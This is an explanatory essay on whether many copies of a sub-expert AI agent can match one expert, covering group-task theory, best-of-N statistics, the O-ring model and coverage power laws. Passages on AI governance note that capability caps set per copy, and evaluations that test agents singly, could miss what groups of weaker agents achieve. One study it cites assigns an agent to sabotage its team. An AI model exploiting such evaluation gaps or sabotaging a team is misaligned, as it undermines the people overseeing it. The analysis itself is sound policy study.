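# Whether many copies of a mediocre AI agent can match one expert

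## What to settle before comparing copies with an expert

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions as it goes and using tools such as a code runner or a web search. Because an agent is software, its operator can run thousands of copies at the same time. The question is whether enough copies, each clearly worse at a job than a skilled specialist, could together do the specialist's work. The answer depends on the job and on what "copy", "expert" and "match" mean, so those terms need defining first.

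### Agents and copies

Most current agents are built around a language model, a neural network trained on text. The network has billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts a little at a time until the network's output scores well. On its own, a trained model only turns input into output. Developers make it an agent by adding a software loop that gives the model a goal, carries out the action its output specifies, feeds back the result and repeats. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), describes a spectrum from passive systems, which supply information and leave the acting to the user, to autonomous ones, which act with little oversight.

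A copy is one running instance of an agent. All copies share the same weights, but each has its own working text, which consists of its instructions, the documents it has opened, and the notes it has made. Two copies can therefore have different information and produce different work. Even with identical instructions, their output usually differs somewhat because the software typically picks each word partly at random.

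A trained AI model is easy to copy because training, the expensive step, happens only once and produces a file. Each copy of that file has all the original's skills immediately, whereas a second human specialist takes decades to raise and educate. Each copy still needs computing power to run. Suppose a company trains a model on 24,000 chips, each of which can later generate 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. If each copy works at 40 tokens a second, one chip can run 50 copies, and the training hardware can run 24,000 × 50 = 1.2 million. Aguirre estimates that about 7 tokens a second would keep up with human thought, so these copies would work faster than that. The calculation ignores the memory each copy needs for its own working text, which can greatly reduce the number of copies on long jobs.

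Published estimates are of that order or higher. *Counting AGIs*, a survey of such figures, cites the researcher Tom Davidson's estimates of three million parallel copies of GPT-5 and thirty million of GPT-6. The research group Epoch AI bases its estimates on the supply of memory chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, conclude that the hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million at once for the strongest models, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound for cheap models at nearly 2 billion. At these upper bounds, an operator gives up about a dozen cheap copies for each strong one and has to judge whether the extra skill is worth the smaller number.

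### What counts as a match

An expert here is a skilled specialist in the task at hand. For a tax question, that means a good practising tax lawyer, not necessarily the best one alive. An agent is "sub-expert", or "mediocre", if its single attempt at the task is clearly worse than the expert's. The label depends on the task as well as the agent, since one agent may be sub-expert at drafting patents and better than most professionals at translating them. Aguirre objects to the term "human-level" AI on similar grounds, because people differ enormously at any given kind of work and AI systems are far ahead of them in some respects and well behind in others.

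Copies of an agent match an expert if they deliver work of the same quality, as reliably, within a stated deadline and budget. They may meet some of these requirements but not others. For example, suppose a lawyer reviews a contract in five hours for $2,000 and misses something serious in one contract out of twenty, while an agent takes ten minutes and charges $4 but misses something serious in six out of twenty. A single copy is far faster and cheaper than the lawyer. Its sound reviews could be as good as the lawyer's, so the two may tie on quality, but the agent is less reliable because it fails six times as often. The lawyer's fee would pay for 500 attempts, of which about 350 would be sound, but the client needs one review to act on. Whether the copies match the lawyer then depends on how the client gets from 500 reviews to one, and on what that step costs.

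The choice of measure matters outside invented examples too, because an agent can outrank all others on benchmarks and still fall short of a particular employer's standard. A November 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* tested six models on real tasks from the group's own operations. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

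### Four ways of combining copies

One method is to have many copies each do the whole job independently, then have someone pick the best attempt. The pool's coverage is the chance that at least one attempt is correct. Coverage is only useful together with selection, which means picking out a correct attempt without an answer key. The check used to select an attempt is called a verifier. It can be a test suite for a computer program, a proof checker for a theorem, or another model's judgement where nothing firmer exists. The client with 500 contract reviews has plenty of coverage but no obvious verifier.

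A group of copies can combine its answers by voting, which returns the most common answer, or by averaging its numerical estimates. This helps only if the answers are comparable and the copies make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may make the same mistakes. If the model reliably overlooks a certain kind of clause, for example, 500 copies will overlook it too. Error correlation measures how strongly the copies' mistakes are related, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones.

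Copies can also divide the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial analysis that no single agent in the group can produce. Agent A coordinates, agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes up the result. Sharing a job also creates extra work and errors, known as coordination overhead. In human teams, this overhead can grow until adding staff to a late software project delays it further (Brooks's law).

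The last method is a chain, in which each copy continues from where another stopped. For example, one copy writes a draft, the next checks it, and a third revises it. A chain can complete a job that involves more text than one copy can handle, but an early mistake may carry through to the end. Most working systems mix the methods. Aguirre describes one that generates several solutions to a mathematics problem, has another instance of the model check each, and uses a third to write a clear explanation. The financial analysis is also partly a chain, because agent C can't read the filings until agent B has found them.

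How much any of this helps depends on the type of task, especially whether the group's result is the sum of its members' work, the best of it or the worst. It also depends on whether the members differ. The agents in the financial example have different tools and skills, so the group gains from variety as much as from size. An operator can imitate this by giving identical copies different tools and instructions, but the copies still share the same underlying model and its limitations.

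### Bostrom's three forms

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The book is about intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains, and it distinguishes three forms they could take.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system, including today's firms and scientific communities. A quality superintelligence works at least as fast as a human mind and is vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom uses this comparison to argue that more chimpanzees, or faster ones, would not match a person, because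 much of what humans can do comes from specific features of the human brain.

Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) have the same "indirect reach", because each could, given time, develop the technology to build the others. They differ in "direct reach", meaning what each can do as it stands. Speed suits long series of steps that have to happen in order. A collective suits problems that call for many perspectives, and problems that break into parts which separate workers can solve and check independently. Quality may solve problems that neither of the others can. These would tend to be problems whose parts depend on one another so closely that nobody can verify a partial solution, or that need a new way of representing the matter. Bostrom writes that in some domains "quantity is a poor substitute for quality", and gives the example of *In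 Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote in a cork-lined bedroom and an office building full of hacks probably could not have written.

This argument rests on examples, and Bostrom concedes that nobody can see clearly which problems belong in the closed category. The argument also concerns superintelligence, which is far beyond the ability of one tax lawyer. A limit on what crowds can do at that level need not apply to ordinary professional work.

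Another of Bostrom's examples applies poorly to copies of one agent, although it seems to support relying on numbers. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times the Earth's population and the same technology. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them are alive there at once, and science advances very quickly. It does so because a larger population is bound to contain more of these rare individuals. A million copies of one mediocre agent include none, and provide only a million attempts by the same agent. The best of those attempts is exceptional only if the agent's work varies enough between attempts.

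Speed and number of copies are easy to confuse because both multiply the amount of thinking done per day, but only speed shortens a job in which every step needs the result of the step before. Forecasters give the two separately. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies by the end of 2027, each at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies are superintelligent, so the forecast is relevant here only to the arithmetic. If a step-by-step job takes 100 days at human speed, one copy at 50 times that speed finishes in two days, while a million copies at human speed still need 100 because only one can work at a time.

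*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter from 2014, compares speed with numbers using the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. The notes suggest that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do, with a possible exception for groups whose members know different things. That seems right for copies. A fast copy can make ten attempts in sequence and use what it learns from the early ones, while ten copies working simultaneously can't do this unless they stop to exchange results. But extra speed doesn't help with a blind spot, which here means a step where an agent's chance of success is zero however often it tries.

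### The stake for AI safety

Some proposals for governing AI, including a detailed one by Aguirre, set limits based on how capable each system is. Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Developers of systems strong in all three would need a regulator's approval before training and would face strict liability, which holds them responsible for harm without proof of fault. Systems that lack one of the properties could claim a "safe harbor" with ordinary liability. These include "weak" AI, meaning AI that is roughly below human expert level at the tasks its developer intends it for. A general, autonomous agent below expert level would therefore face the lighter rules, but it would still need registration, independent audits and a safety case, which is a documented argument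 that the risk of major harm is acceptably low.

This kind of ceiling on each copy limits what a group can do only if adding more copies cannot make up for their lack of skill. If a thousand weak copies can do an expert's work, a developer can keep every copy under the ceiling and still get that work done by deploying a thousand of them.

Aguirre's plan would cap the rate of computation behind an AI system's output at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The cap covers every computation that could have changed the output, so copies that contribute to one another's work are counted together. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to keep pace with a human reader or writer. On those figures, the cap allows 10,000 to 100,000 copies in one system, which is enough to staff a very large firm but not a workforce of millions. The number will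 rise as models come to need less computation. Aguirre also recommends building highly capable systems from components that are individually far from dangerous, with humans able to follow how the parts work together.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that human-level general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it, and that evaluators who test agents one at a time could miss its arrival. They want evaluators to watch for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

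People who expect many copies to match an expert can point to research institutes, which tackle problems that would defeat any one polymath. A group of copies also has advantages over an institute. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information at very high bandwidth and that one coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of management. Bostrom adds that identical programs with a common goal avoid the conflicts of interest that hamper human groups. Copies are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continues, a team of copies that costs thirteen times an expert's fee this year will cost about the same as the expert next year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as fast as raw computing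 power.

Doubts that many copies can match an expert rest mainly on tasks that AI systems cannot do and on limited hardware. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* noted that people could do many tasks that AI systems could not do with any amount of computation, though Epoch AI expected the range of such tasks to shrink. Adding copies does not help with those tasks. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that progress in AI research depends on experiments, which need the same chips that the copies would use. If an artificial researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human, the magazine argues, the sensible number of copies to run is zero. This argument is strong where workers and experiments compete for hardware, but it has little force for contract review, where they do not.

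Evidence from human science is harder to interpret. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in four published lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter roughly guessed that the number of scientists rose by a similar factor, which would mean the extra scientists added almost nothing to the total. Other participants replied that the easy discoveries had been made first. One, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment was much harder than the one before. Output per scientist would fall in such a field even if every new scientist contributed fully.

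## Sorting the task by how contributions combine

Adding workers speeds up some jobs, does nothing for others and makes a few worse. The psychologist Ivan Steiner explained much of this variation in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), a book about small groups of people. He sorted tasks by how members' contributions combine into a group result. The usual version of his list has five types.

| Type | The group's result | Everyday example | Example with AI agents | Effect of adding copies |
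|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of the members' work | Bagging leaves in a park | Translating 10,000 product descriptions | Output grows in proportion |
| Disjunctive | One member's attempt, ideally the best | Solving a riddle | Writing a function that passes a set of tests | The chance of success grows, by less each time |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member's work | Climbing a mountain roped together | Converting a program to a new language, one module per copy, when one faulty module stops it running | The chance of success falls |
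| Compensatory | The average of the members' estimates | Guessing the temperature of a room | Estimating next quarter's sales | Random errors shrink and common errors remain |
| Discretionary | Whatever mixture the group chooses | Planning a family holiday | A coordinating agent that may hold a vote, merge drafts or adopt one copy's answer | Depends on the rule the group chooses |

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe how a group's potential changes as it grows. On an additive task, twice as many equally good members can do twice as much. On a disjunctive task, the gains shrink quickly. If each member has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% with two members and 87.5% with three, but a twenty-first member raises it by less than one in a million. On a conjunctive task, a larger group is more likely to include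 someone very weak. Copies of one agent have the same skill, but any of them can have a bad run, so the risk of failure rises with each extra copy whose part has to succeed.

On compensatory tasks, where the estimates are averaged, adding copies improves accuracy up to a point. Suppose each copy's sales estimate is off by about 20% in a random direction, and a bias in the model adds another 5% to every estimate. Averaging 100 independent estimates reduces the random error to only about 2%, but the 5% bias remains however many copies contribute.

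Steiner also separated divisible tasks, which a group can split into different subtasks, from unitary ones, which it can't. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives moving a piano as an example of a unitary task, because everyone has to work on it at once. Dividing a conjunctive task can help a group do better than its weakest member could alone. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the example of a roped climbing party that sends its best climbers ahead over a difficult passage to fix ropes and help the others. A team of identical copies has no stronger member to use in this way, but its operator could bring in a stronger model or a person for the difficult part.

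### Process loss

A group's potential is what it would achieve if it combined its members' separate abilities perfectly. Steiner called the gap between this potential and the group's actual performance "process loss". Later researchers added "process gains", which occur when a group does better than its members' separate work would allow.

In the oldest example, which involved physical work, Max Ringelmann reported in 1913 that the average weight each person pulled fell as the group grew. Later experiments traced much of the loss to members not all pulling hardest at the same moment.

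In brainstorming, the conversation itself causes the loss. Researchers compare a group that meets in one room with a "nominal group" of the same size, whose members sit apart and write separate lists. The experimenter merges the lists and counts each duplicated idea once. Meetings hardly ever produce as many ideas as nominal groups, and on average their ideas are no better. The main reason is that only one person can speak at a time. An operator can easily run copies as a nominal group by starting them separately and merging the results, but can't know beforehand how many of the copies' ideas will be duplicates.

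On disjunctive tasks, groups fail by choosing the wrong proposal. In a 1954 study by Torrance, which Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe, US Air Force crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner worked on a problem together. One in ten crews failed to adopt the right answer when the pilot had found it before the discussion, compared with one in three when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it. Groups do better on problems with a "eureka effect", where people recognise the correct solution as soon as somebody proposes it.

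AI agents can lose a good answer in discussion too. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put teams of four agents through four rounds of discussion followed by a majority vote. In one exercise, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and only one agent had the information behind the US Coast Guard's expert ranking. Some teams were four copies of the same model, so only this information made the agent an expert. The teams did substantially worse than the informed agent did alone, even when their instructions identified the expert and pressed the others to defer to it. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

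Pappu and colleagues also gave standard question sets to teams of different models, which scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. If the best member got 80 of 100 questions right, the team would get between 47 and 75. Larger teams did worse. The habit of compromise had one benefit, since teams lost very little when one agent was told to sabotage them. The ranking exercises used small models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at deferring. Still, an operator who knows which copy has the relevant information should probably use that copy's answer without making it persuade the others.

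### Groups that beat their best member

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found a puzzle on which discussion produces a clear gain. Ten letters, A to J, stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. The solvers then guess the value of one letter and learn whether they are right. They try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. Some sums are much more informative than others. A + B often doesn't identify any letter, but all ten letters together add up to 45, so that sum reveals the letters for 4 and 5 in a single trial.

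In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues gave two of these puzzles to individuals and to groups of two to five people. Groups of three or more needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex sums. Groups of three, four and five did about equally well, and pairs did worse.

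*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found a similar pattern with 90 students. Trios took 6.7 trials on average, against 8.5 for the best of three people working separately, while pairs only equalled the best of two. Part of the trios' advantage seems to have come from checking. Only 20% of trios ever repeated a sum they had already tried, compared with 53% of pairs and 60% of individuals, although with just ten trios this difference could be chance. The trios also chose better sums, which gave them enough information to identify 1.64 letters per trial on average, against 1.18 for the best individuals.

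The puzzle suits groups because anyone who can do arithmetic can follow a correct deduction once somebody explains it. Laughlin and Ellis argued in 1986 that group members can demonstrate an answer to one another under four conditions. The members must accept the same system of reasoning and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who can't find the answer must know enough to recognise it, and whoever finds it must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it. The letters puzzle meets all four conditions. It also lets people combine partial deductions, so a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members reached alone.

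Groups did less well at inferring a general rule from examples. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) found that groups of four matched the best of four individuals at rejecting hypotheses that didn't fit the evidence, but only the second-best at finding the correct one. One counterexample can refute a rule, but several rules may fit all the examples, and then nobody in the group can prove which one is right.

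The gains stopped at three people, so these experiments support having a few copies check one another's reasoning but don't suggest that 3,000 copies would outdo three. The students also differed in skill, which copies of one model can't do. Wiley and Jensen found signs that a trio benefited from having just one member who was good at algebra.

### Rosen's mediocre singers

The economist Sherwin Rosen wrote *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* describes his argument that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Rosen wrote that hearing one mediocre singer after another "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". His explanation also depends on technology such as the phonograph, which allows very few sellers to serve an entire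 market. A slightly better performer can then attract most of the customers.

The remark about singers is an assumption about what listeners want, which Rosen's economics doesn't prove. *Substitution and Superstars* (Perri, 2014) argues that the model doesn't need this assumption, because more talented people produce more, and that alone makes total earnings rise steeply with talent. The assumption is convincing wherever the customer uses one performance at a time and cares how good it is, since a patient, for example, can't combine three clumsy operations into one good one. The assumption is much less convincing for the 10,000 product descriptions, where the client may be content with adequate translations.

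Rosen's premise also leaves room for selection. A thousand mediocre singers give a listener a thousand mediocre performances, but a producer who records them all and releases only the best take may have something good. Copying an agent makes this kind of selection easy to try. The point about technology is less favourable to mediocre agents, because a better model is just as easy to copy. A mediocre agent's main competitor may therefore be a stronger agent rather than the human expert.

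### How good the best of many attempts is

When an attempt either passes or fails, the operator can calculate coverage with a short formula. In many other jobs, such as writing an essay or producing a design, quality varies by degree, and the operator wants to know how good the best of N attempts will be.

The usual starting point is a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two thirds of attempts fall within one standard deviation (a measure of how widely attempts vary) of the mean. If a single attempt has probability p of reaching some level, reaching it takes 1/p independent attempts on average. About 0.135% of a normal distribution lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, so reaching that level takes an average of 1/0.00135, or about 740, attempts. The table gives this average for other levels, and for an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail,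 and a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Exponential | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 44 | 20 | never |
| 3 | 740 | 55 | never |
| 4 | 32,000 | 150 | never |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 400 | never |
| 6 | 1 billion | 1,100 | never |

With a normal distribution, each additional standard deviation multiplies the number of attempts needed by more than the one before. Going from three standard deviations to four takes 43 times as many attempts, and going from five to six takes 290 times as many. Increasing the number of attempts from a thousand to a million raises the best result only from about 3.2 standard deviations to 4.9. These figures are averages. An operator who makes 740 attempts, the average needed to reach three standard deviations, has a 63% chance of reaching that level and needs about 2,200 attempts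 for a 95% chance.

The standard deviation here is that of the agent's own attempts, so the number of copies needed depends heavily on how consistent the agent is. Suppose a judge marks essays out of 100, the agent averages 50 and the expert averages 80. If the agent's marks have a standard deviation of 10, the expert's average is three standard deviations above the agent's, and the operator needs about 740 essays to get one that good. If the standard deviation is 5, the gap is six standard deviations and the operator needs a billion essays. Raising the agent's average to 55, with the standard deviation still at 5, reduces that to 3.5 million, a factor of about 290.

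A normal distribution gives every level of quality some chance, however small, so in theory enough attempts always succeed. A real agent may have a ceiling, like the uniform distribution in the table. There is a ceiling, for example, when an essay depends on a fact the model doesn't contain and can't look up. Real quality may also have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution, for example if a lucky early choice improves everything after it. In that case, about a thousand attempts could achieve what would take a billion under the normal distribution. A trial run of 50 attempts provides very little evidence about which of these is true, because it will include few results from the top of the range, if any.

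The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone can identify the best one. When quality is a matter of degree, the attempt with the highest mark is often one that the judge has overrated. Suppose quality and marks both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.5. An attempt marked four standard deviations above the mean is then, on average, only two above it in quality. It takes about 32,000 attempts to get one mark that high, whereas a perfect judge would find an attempt of roughly the same quality among 44.

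### Kremer's O-ring model

Some jobs have many parts, and failure in any one of them ruins the whole. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of such work after the O-rings, the small seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes a firm whose product requires n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Expected output is

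E(y) = k<sup>α</sup> × (q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>n</sub>) × n × B

where k is the firm's capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when every task goes perfectly. The important part is the bracket, which multiplies the workers' skills together.

With ten tasks and a skill of 0.9 at each, the product keeps 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35 of its value on average. With a skill of 0.99, it keeps 0.90. Workers who are 10% better at each task produce 2.6 times as much with ten tasks, and about 117 times as much with fifty. Poor work on one task also wastes good work on the others. Kremer calculates that halving the workers' skill at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts production by 75%.

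Kremer assumes at the start that a firm can't replace one good chef or quarterback with two mediocre ones, and he works out what would follow for wages and firms. His model therefore can't be cited as proof that mediocre copies can't replace an expert. The assumption also applies only within one production chain, and a firm can run as many complete chains as it likes. An operator could run 1,000 chains of ten mediocre copies and expect about 350 sound products. That may suit a manufacturer who can spot the faulty ones and throw them away, but it is little use to a client who needs one product and can't tell which are sound.

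Kremer also considers a critical task, such as flying an aeroplane, where one worker serves as a backup for another. If two workers with a skill of 0.9 fail independently, and the second always notices and repairs the first one's failure, the task fails only when both workers do, one time in a hundred. With a pair on each of ten tasks, all ten succeed together 90% of the time, the same as with ten experts at 0.99 without backups. Kremer left the best number of workers per task to later research.

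Independence matters here too, and Kremer assumes it throughout. If copies fail together, a backup is less useful, but a chain without backups becomes more reliable because the mistakes fall on the same few products and leave the rest sound. If all ten workers fail on the same tenth of the products, 90% are sound, compared with 35% if they fail independently.

Kremer concludes that the most skilled people should work last if workers can catch mistakes between stages, because a late mistake wastes the most earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt then painted the face and hands. A client could likewise assign cheap copies to the early stages and an expert to the last.

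### Classifying a real job

Five questions are usually enough to place a job, or a part of one.

1. Does the client use everything the copies produce, or only one piece of it? If everything counts, the job is additive and numbers help in proportion. If the client keeps a single attempt, it is disjunctive.
2. How would anyone recognise the right attempt? Without a eureka effect or a good verifier, the group may produce the answer and then adopt a different one.
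3. Can one mistake spoil the result? If so, the job is conjunctive, and the client should count the separate points where it can go wrong. The count partly depends on the description. Kremer notes that a waiter can be doing one task with a skill of 0.97, or three (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the check) with a skill of about 0.99 each. Describing the same work in smaller pieces doesn't make it riskier.
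4. Is the result a quantity that each copy can estimate separately? Averaging may then help, and the job is compensatory.
5. Has anyone decided how to combine the contributions? If not, the job is discretionary, and the operator should choose a rule in advance. The agents that Pappu and colleagues tested drifted towards compromise when left to discuss freely.

Most real jobs have parts that fall into different categories. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022) classes a research team proving a theorem as disjunctive, since the team does as well as its best member. But a long proof may depend on dozens of smaller results, and a false one can invalidate it, so each attempt at the proof is itself a conjunctive task. Searching the literature for results to build on is closer to additive.

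Contract review is also a mixture. In the earlier example, the agent produced a sound review 70% of the time, against the lawyer's 95%. Suppose each contract contains ten risky clauses. A sound review must catch all ten, so the task is conjunctive across clauses. An agent that catches each clause with probability 0.965 would catch all ten 70% of the time, matching the example. But catching any one clause is disjunctive. If two copies review the contract and the client merges their lists, the merged list omits a clause only when both copies miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens about 0.12% of the time for each clause, and the merged list is complete for 98.8% of contracts.

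On those assumptions, $8 worth of copies catches more than the lawyer. But merging the lists also merges the false alarms, and somebody has to check them. The result also depends on the copies missing different clauses. If one contract in five contains a kind of clause that the model never recognises, no number of copies will produce a complete list for more than 80% of contracts, and the lawyer remains the more reliable choice.

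## Estimating what repeated attempts will yield

Merging two contract reviews helped because the merged review missed a clause only if both copies overlooked it. Similarly, when a job needs only one good attempt, the pool fails only if every copy fails. An operator can run a small trial to estimate the pool's coverage, the chance that it contains at least one good attempt, before paying for thousands of copies. Selecting a good attempt from the pool needs a separate estimate, and it often limits results more than coverage does.

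### Coverage when every task is equally hard

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

The psychologist Irving Lorge and the statistician Herbert Solomon used this formula in 1955 to predict how often groups of people would solve puzzles with a eureka effect. They assumed that a group solves a puzzle whenever at least one member could solve it alone. A group that falls short of the prediction has failed to use answers its members had, as the Air Force crews did when they ignored the gunner.

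The table gives the number of attempts needed for three levels of coverage.

| Success rate of one attempt | 50% coverage | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

An agent that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 230 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, reaching that 90% takes about 2.3/p attempts, so an agent one-tenth as likely to succeed needs ten times as many. This increase is much smaller than in the essay example, where lowering the agent's average by one standard deviation multiplied the number of attempts by about 290. At $4 an attempt, the price in the contract example, 230 attempts cost $920, less than half the lawyer's fee.

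### When tasks differ in difficulty

Two agents can have the same average success rate of 1% but gain different amounts from repeated attempts. Suppose one has a 1% chance on every task, while the other has a 2% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. With 230 attempts per task, the first agent solves 90% of the tasks at least once and the second solves 49.5%. More attempts can't take the second agent past 50%.

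Coverage for a set of tasks is the average of 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> over the tasks, using each task's own p. Putting the average p into the formula instead overestimates coverage whenever p varies between tasks, sometimes by a lot. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have given 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

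An operator should therefore measure success task by task. Suppose a trial makes 100 attempts at one task and three are correct. The coverage of ten attempts is the chance that ten drawn at random from the 100 include at least one correct attempt, which is about 27%. The operator repeats this calculation for each task and averages the results.

If every attempt in a trial fails, the operator can't tell whether the agent has a blind spot or just a very low success rate. After 300 failed attempts, the operator can be 95% confident only that the success rate, p, is below about 1%. If p is 0.5%, the agent will usually succeed within another few hundred attempts, but if p is zero, it will never succeed.

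### Why average coverage follows a power law

In 2024, users and developers often gave a model one attempt at each problem, but Brown, Juravsky and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 in *Large Language Monkeys*. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt.

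Repeated attempts could also save money. With the same agent software, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whether a smaller model did better depended on the task. With the same amount of computation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered more of the mathematics problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model nearly always did better on CodeContests.

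In some of the results, success was spread unevenly across problems. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, answered 0.27% of mathematics problems correctly with one attempt and solved 57% at least once with 10,000 attempts per problem. If it had a 0.27% chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Even the 57% may be too high, since the test checked only the final answer and some correct answers could have been lucky guesses. On CodeContests, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

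These models are long out of date, but the curves had a regular shape that is still useful for forecasting. In many cases, Brown and colleagues could fit average coverage with

log(coverage) ≈ −a × N<sup>−b</sup>

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the tasks. Once coverage is high, this means that the unsolved share of tasks falls roughly in proportion to N<sup>−b</sup>, which is a power law. If b is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. If b is 0.3, it takes about ten times as many.

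On a single task with success rate p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) attributes the slower decline in the average across tasks to a long tail of tasks with tiny success rates. After N attempts, the agent has solved nearly all the tasks where p is well above 1/N and hardly any where it is well below, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks as a power law as N grows, so does the unsolved share.

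The fitted curve can forecast coverage well. Iyengar fitted it to 32 attempts per task on mathematics and programming problems and predicted coverage at up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of 2.6 percentage points. But the curve doesn't allow for tasks the agent can never solve, so it always predicts that enough attempts will solve everything. If an operator's tasks include such blind spots, actual coverage will level off, possibly far beyond the end of the trial.

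### How far to trust an accepted answer

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, its false positive rate. Out of 10,000 attempts by an agent with a p of 5%, 500 are correct and 9,500 are wrong. If f is 5%, the verifier accepts the 500 correct attempts and 475 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct 500/975, or 51%, of the time. In general,

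accuracy of an accepted answer = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If f is 1%, the verifier accepts only 95 wrong attempts and the accuracy rises to 84%. The formula does not include N because more attempts add correct and wrong acceptances in the same proportion, though they do make it more likely that the verifier accepts something.

Iyengar gives the full formula for an operator who submits one accepted attempt at random. The chance of submitting a correct answer is the accuracy above multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. For an agent with a p of 5%, this gives:

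| Attempts | Coverage | Correct answer submitted, f = 1% | Correct answer submitted, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 80% | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 84% | 51% |

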